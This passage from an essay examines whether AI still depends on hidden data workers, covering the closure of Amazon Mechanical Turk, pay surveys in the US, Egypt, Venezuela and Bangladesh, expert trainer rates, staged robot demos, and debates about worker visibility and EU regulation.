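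Irani wants workers to have the right to see and correct the data about them, with no exemption for fraud detection. Companies reply that openness would help cheats. Irani answers with a principle from computer security, that a secure system should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Good encryption meets this standard because its key stays secret. A fraud detector may have no such secret, and someone who knows that it flags shared internet addresses can use a different one.

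Her proposal for compensation avoids this difficulty because Amazon would not have to reveal anything about how it detects fraud. Amazon would estimate a wrongly suspended worker's lost wages from past earnings, then add something for the distress and the time spent getting the account back. A worker who usually made $150 a week would receive at least $300 for a two-week suspension.

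## Does AI still depend on hidden workers, and is hiding them the problem?

Amazon closed AMT on September 30, 2026, almost ten years after Irani's essay came out. Most of her examples of workers behind automation came from AMT, so the closure looks like evidence against her first claim, that automated systems need people to train and calibrate them. Amazon gave no reason, but TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) links the closure to AI taking over some of AMT's simple data tasks. Researchers in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46 percent of AMT workers were themselves using AI models to complete their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Requesters who wanted human judgment may therefore have received AI output.

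### Where the work went

Much of the work had already moved elsewhere. Krista Pawloski, the Turkopticon organizer, told CNBC that AMT had been in decline for years, as Amazon put less into it and workers left for competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all recruit people to train AI models, and The Next Web describes the market for labeled data as larger than before. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that in July 2026 Amazon also stopped taking new customers for two related services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI. Some insurance and travel companies were still buying simple data work on AMT when the closing notice appeared, and Pawloski said they were scrambling for a replacement.

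*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The respondents worked for 28 vendors, firms that supply labor to companies such as Google. One respondent, Kirn Gill II, rates search results for Google through the vendor Telus. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill judges which page of results serves the user better. Other data workers write sample answers for chatbots, grade the chatbots' replies, or try to get a model to produce harmful output.

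The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received pay for time without tasks. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would make $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Time limits can cut pay further. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might run for three hours, and getting five minutes' pay even if the check took ten.

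The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. This makes the percentages uncertain, but that matters less for Irani's first claim, which only requires that companies building AI still buy this work.

Pay is far lower in Egypt. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) received between 600 and 700 answers to most of their survey questions. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, above the Egyptian average, which the researchers put at $1.01. But they earned an average of just $58.76 a month, against a minimum wage of about $147, mainly because they averaged 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Forty hours a week at the same rate would bring in about $211 a month, but respondents complained that the flow of work was unreliable.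 Three in four depended on platform pay to cover their bills, and 70 percent had at least a bachelor's degree.

Raymond and colleagues contrast the $1.22 with the $4.43 average that the International Labour Organization reported in 2018. That average covered workers in many countries, so the gap isn't evidence that Egyptian pay fell.

Julián Posada, who teaches at Yale, interviewed 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, for his book *Platform Extractivism*. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an extract from the book, follows one family who lost their income in the pandemic. The 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive and labeled cars, signs and roads on an old school computer until he had earned 18 cents. His father, a computer science teacher, made just over $2 on his first day. By December 2020 the whole family was labeling, and on their best day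 they earned $20. Within months the best-paid tasks had disappeared, and they could no longer earn the $5 a week that Hive required before it would pay them. Their experience shows how quickly a platform can withdraw an income, but Posada spoke to them in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so their earnings aren't evidence of what Venezuelans earn now.

At the other end of the market, companies advertise for professionals. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) puts the top rate for attorneys at $400. Many experts get less. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's running tally, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at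 another. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited biologists as experts and then given them the same tasks as everybody else.

High pay doesn't bring security either. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her job to ChatGPT and then found work through Mercor. She wrote questions that people might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later told the group it was over. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

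### Can AI learn without them?

Companies still buy human judgment, though less of the kind that Amazon Mechanical Turk sold. Irani's second claim was that they always will. Antonio Casilli, the sociologist who commented on her White House talk, agrees. "Data work will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI," he says in Arets, *The myth of automation*. He reasons that developers have to keep training their systems, adapt them to new customers and check them for errors.

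Casilli estimates the workforce at around 150 million people worldwide and growing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the companies behind the large general-purpose models rely on tens of thousands of workers, but say nobody has the data for a firm count. Casilli's figure presumably includes many other kinds of online work.

His reasons show that someone has to do the work, but not how many people it takes. Developers have several ways to get more training out of less human labeling, which the interview doesn't mention.

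A second model can grade answers in place of a paid rater. It compares pairs of answers against principles the developer has written, for example that an answer should not invent facts. People still write the principles, and they need to check a sample of the second model's choices, because its mistakes carry over to the model being trained.

Developers can also use synthetic data, which a model generates. For Amazon's duplicate pens, a model could write thousands of listings and mark which ones describe the same pen, and no worker would have to compare them. This works as long as the generated listings resemble real ones, so changes in how merchants write listings remain a problem.

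Automatic checking removes the most labor. A program can run a piece of code to check its output, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. A model can then make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that pass, without a person looking at any of them. People may still choose the problems and write the tests. 凤凰网 credits automatic checking for models mastering programming while they were still unreliable at other office work. A program can't run a financial analysis or an advertisement to find out whether it is good.

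AI companies therefore pay professionals to write the missing tests, which is what Katya's lists were for. This can save a lot of money. In an invented example, an expert paid $150 an hour spends four hours on a list for one task, which costs $600, and a model uses the list to grade 10,000 attempts. A rater paid $15 an hour who spent five minutes on each attempt would need about 833 hours and cost about $12,500.

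Total demand for people depends on whether developers take on new tasks faster than they save labor on old ones. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, expects them to, arguing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models improve. Foody has a financial interest in this view because he sells that knowledge, but investors are betting on it too. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the year before. It also plans to open an office in Asia to win clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

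That evidence is about the next few years, so it doesn't establish "always." That word is easiest to defend where people themselves set the standard, since an advertisement is only good if it works on its readers. But nobody has to pay these people for their judgments, just as nobody has to pay shoppers who return the wrong cartridge. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) points out that ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect judgments from users for free, and that such feedback saves companies millions on checks that workers would otherwise do.

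### Are the workers still hidden?

In robotics, workers are still hidden much as Irani described. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) draws on a year spent inside a robotics lab. After months of failure, the lab's humanoid robot reached for a bottle and opened the cap, a moment that became one second of a demo video. The video left out the failed attempts, the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, and how they had arranged the room around its limits.

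Live events also hid the people helping the robots. At one conference, a speaker asked his humanoid for a hug and it hugged him, while an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled it out of the audience's sight. In a robot race, four engineers went round the course with their machine, two supporting a frame in case the robot fell and two steering. The camera operator kept all four out of the picture.

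Miller noticed that the engineers also played down their own work, without being told to. Repairs often took several days and sometimes two weeks, but one engineer described the team's work as "just tinkering." These were roboticists and trained operators, not pieceworkers, so hidden work can require specialized skills. But Miller saw only one lab and a few events, and one would expect the most staging at a demo.

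Data work is much better known than it was in 2016. Posada told Hendrix that the principles for ethical AI that universities and companies began publishing around 2018 rarely mentioned labor. Raymond and colleagues date the change to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when news stories about the "hidden cost of AI" brought data work into public debate. There are now several books on the subject, including Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work*, Casilli's *Waiting for Robots* and Posada's. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project covered by Tech Policy Press, workers answer questions about their own conditions in a format that goes back to a questionnaire by Karl Marx.

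This publicity has revealed more about the workforce's existence than about who does which job. People who know that humans train chatbots usually can't find out who trained a particular one, or on what terms. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client," so she never learned whose model she was training. Secrecy agreements have a similar effect in Bangladesh, where Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 platform workers and people around them over eight months of fieldwork for *'Ghostcrafting AI'*. Clients forbade workers to put finished projects in their portfolios, and some threatened legal action against anyone who claimed credit. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls even the better-paid trainers "an invisible workforce."

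### Do companies gain from hiding them?

Irani's fourth claim rested partly on investors paying more for a software company than for a staffing firm. Mercor doesn't fit this claim well. It advertises its experts, and Foody writes that AI "is only as useful as the human expertise behind it," yet investors doubled the company's valuation. A supplier of data work evidently doesn't have to hide its workers to attract investors, at least when those workers are doctors and lawyers.

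Other companies have gained in the way Irani described. Williams and Miceli mention workers in Madagascar who watched the feeds of supposedly AI-powered security cameras day and night, and they blame pressure from venture capitalists for companies hiding such workers. The AI labs are a different case. They sell the product that customers think of as automatic, and Mercor promoted its own name but didn't tell Katya its client's.

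The labs also gain from subcontracting. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, chains of vendors separate workers from the companies that ultimately pay for their labor, which makes it hard for them to get a complaint heard. This advantage is a legal one, and a lab would keep it even if every customer knew about the workers.

### Would being seen help the workers?

In *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* (2021), whose title echoes one by Irani and Silberman, Noopur Raval asks how and for whom data work is invisible, and what happens once people see the workers. The work is hidden from customers and the public, but not from the workers themselves or the platforms that time and grade it. It isn't obvious what customers and the public would do for the workers if they could see the work.

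Press coverage of AI's hidden workers has not clearly raised their pay. Williams and Miceli welcomed the coverage in 2023 but thought it "certainly not enough." They cited a wage of $15 an hour for American contractors who worked on ChatGPT, which they called very low, though workers in Kenya got less than $2 for similar tasks. Two years later, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed American workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. The two groups of American workers are not the same, so the comparison is rough.

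AMT's workers had probably received more attention than any other data workers, but it did little for them when the site closed. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of them saw Amazon's banner about the closure. Most of the workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed everyone two days later, about a month before the site shut.

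In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) reviewed 313 papers on labor in human-computer interaction and found that studies of invisible labor mostly aimed to document the work or support the people doing it. They think researchers should instead ask how companies profit from it. They draw on Marx's idea of surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their wages. Many economists reject Marx's theory of value, but researchers can study how companies profit from invisible labor without it, as Irani and Silberman's example of the translation startup shows.

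Qin and Cheon doubt that public recognition gives workers what they need, and suggest that wages and working conditions may deserve more attention. Their example is unpaid work, where a tool that records a worker's hours provides evidence after the employer has underpaid. A designer could instead ask why the job comes in fragments with unpaid gaps between them, and try to close the gaps. For someone in the American survey who earns $15 an hour and waits eight hours a week, pay for waiting would add $120 a week.

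Exposure can also threaten things that workers value, because someone who hears only that these jobs are exploitative might be glad to see them go. Respondents to the American survey liked working from home and choosing their hours, and 34 percent reported a disability. One Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the company fixed some of its problems. Kauffman came to AMT in 2015 because illness forced her to work from home, and Pawloski went full time there so she could look after a son with special needs. Rahman and Sultana found that people in poorer communities in Bangladesh regard platform work as a prestigious technology job. Schlosser (2026) reports in *‘Losing a piece of my life’* that when AMT closed, workers on online forums reacted with nostalgia as well as anxiety.

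Higher pay can also put workers at risk of losing their jobs. Gill earned $14 an hour in Missouri and expected Telus to drop him when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

Some workers hide on purpose. Some in Bangladesh disguise their location and borrow identity documents to pose as freelancers in the United States. An Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, and another said that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. Most of the workers in Katya's story asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They could benefit from publicity about their conditions as long as it didn't identify them.

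People can value flexible work even when its terms are unfair. Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that AMT promised flexibility to people with medical problems or family duties, who then worked under a profound imbalance of power. Kauffman rejects the idea that she chose low pay, since she had no meaningful alternative. Many respondents to the American survey wanted to stay in their jobs if the pay and conditions improved, so they wanted both flexibility and a decent wage.

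Secrecy itself also does some harm. A worker at the vendor Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that nondisclosure agreements had weakened her résumé because she couldn't describe what she had done. The Bangladeshi workers with empty portfolios have the same problem. Being able to claim their work would help these workers directly by making it easier to find a better job.

Kauffman makes a broader case for visibility. The United States has no comprehensive federal law protecting data workers, and she doubts that lawmakers can regulate the industry responsibly without understanding who these workers are and what they do. Casilli proposes regulation, worker-owned platforms, and a basic income for data workers funded by taxes on large technology companies. All three would need political support, which is hard to win for workers most people don't know about.

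Europe has gone further with regulation. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers employment status and management by algorithm, and gave member states until December 2026 to pass their own rules. The Next Web notes that it applies to microtask platforms. Workers who have a right to the minimum wage keep that right even if customers don't know they exist.
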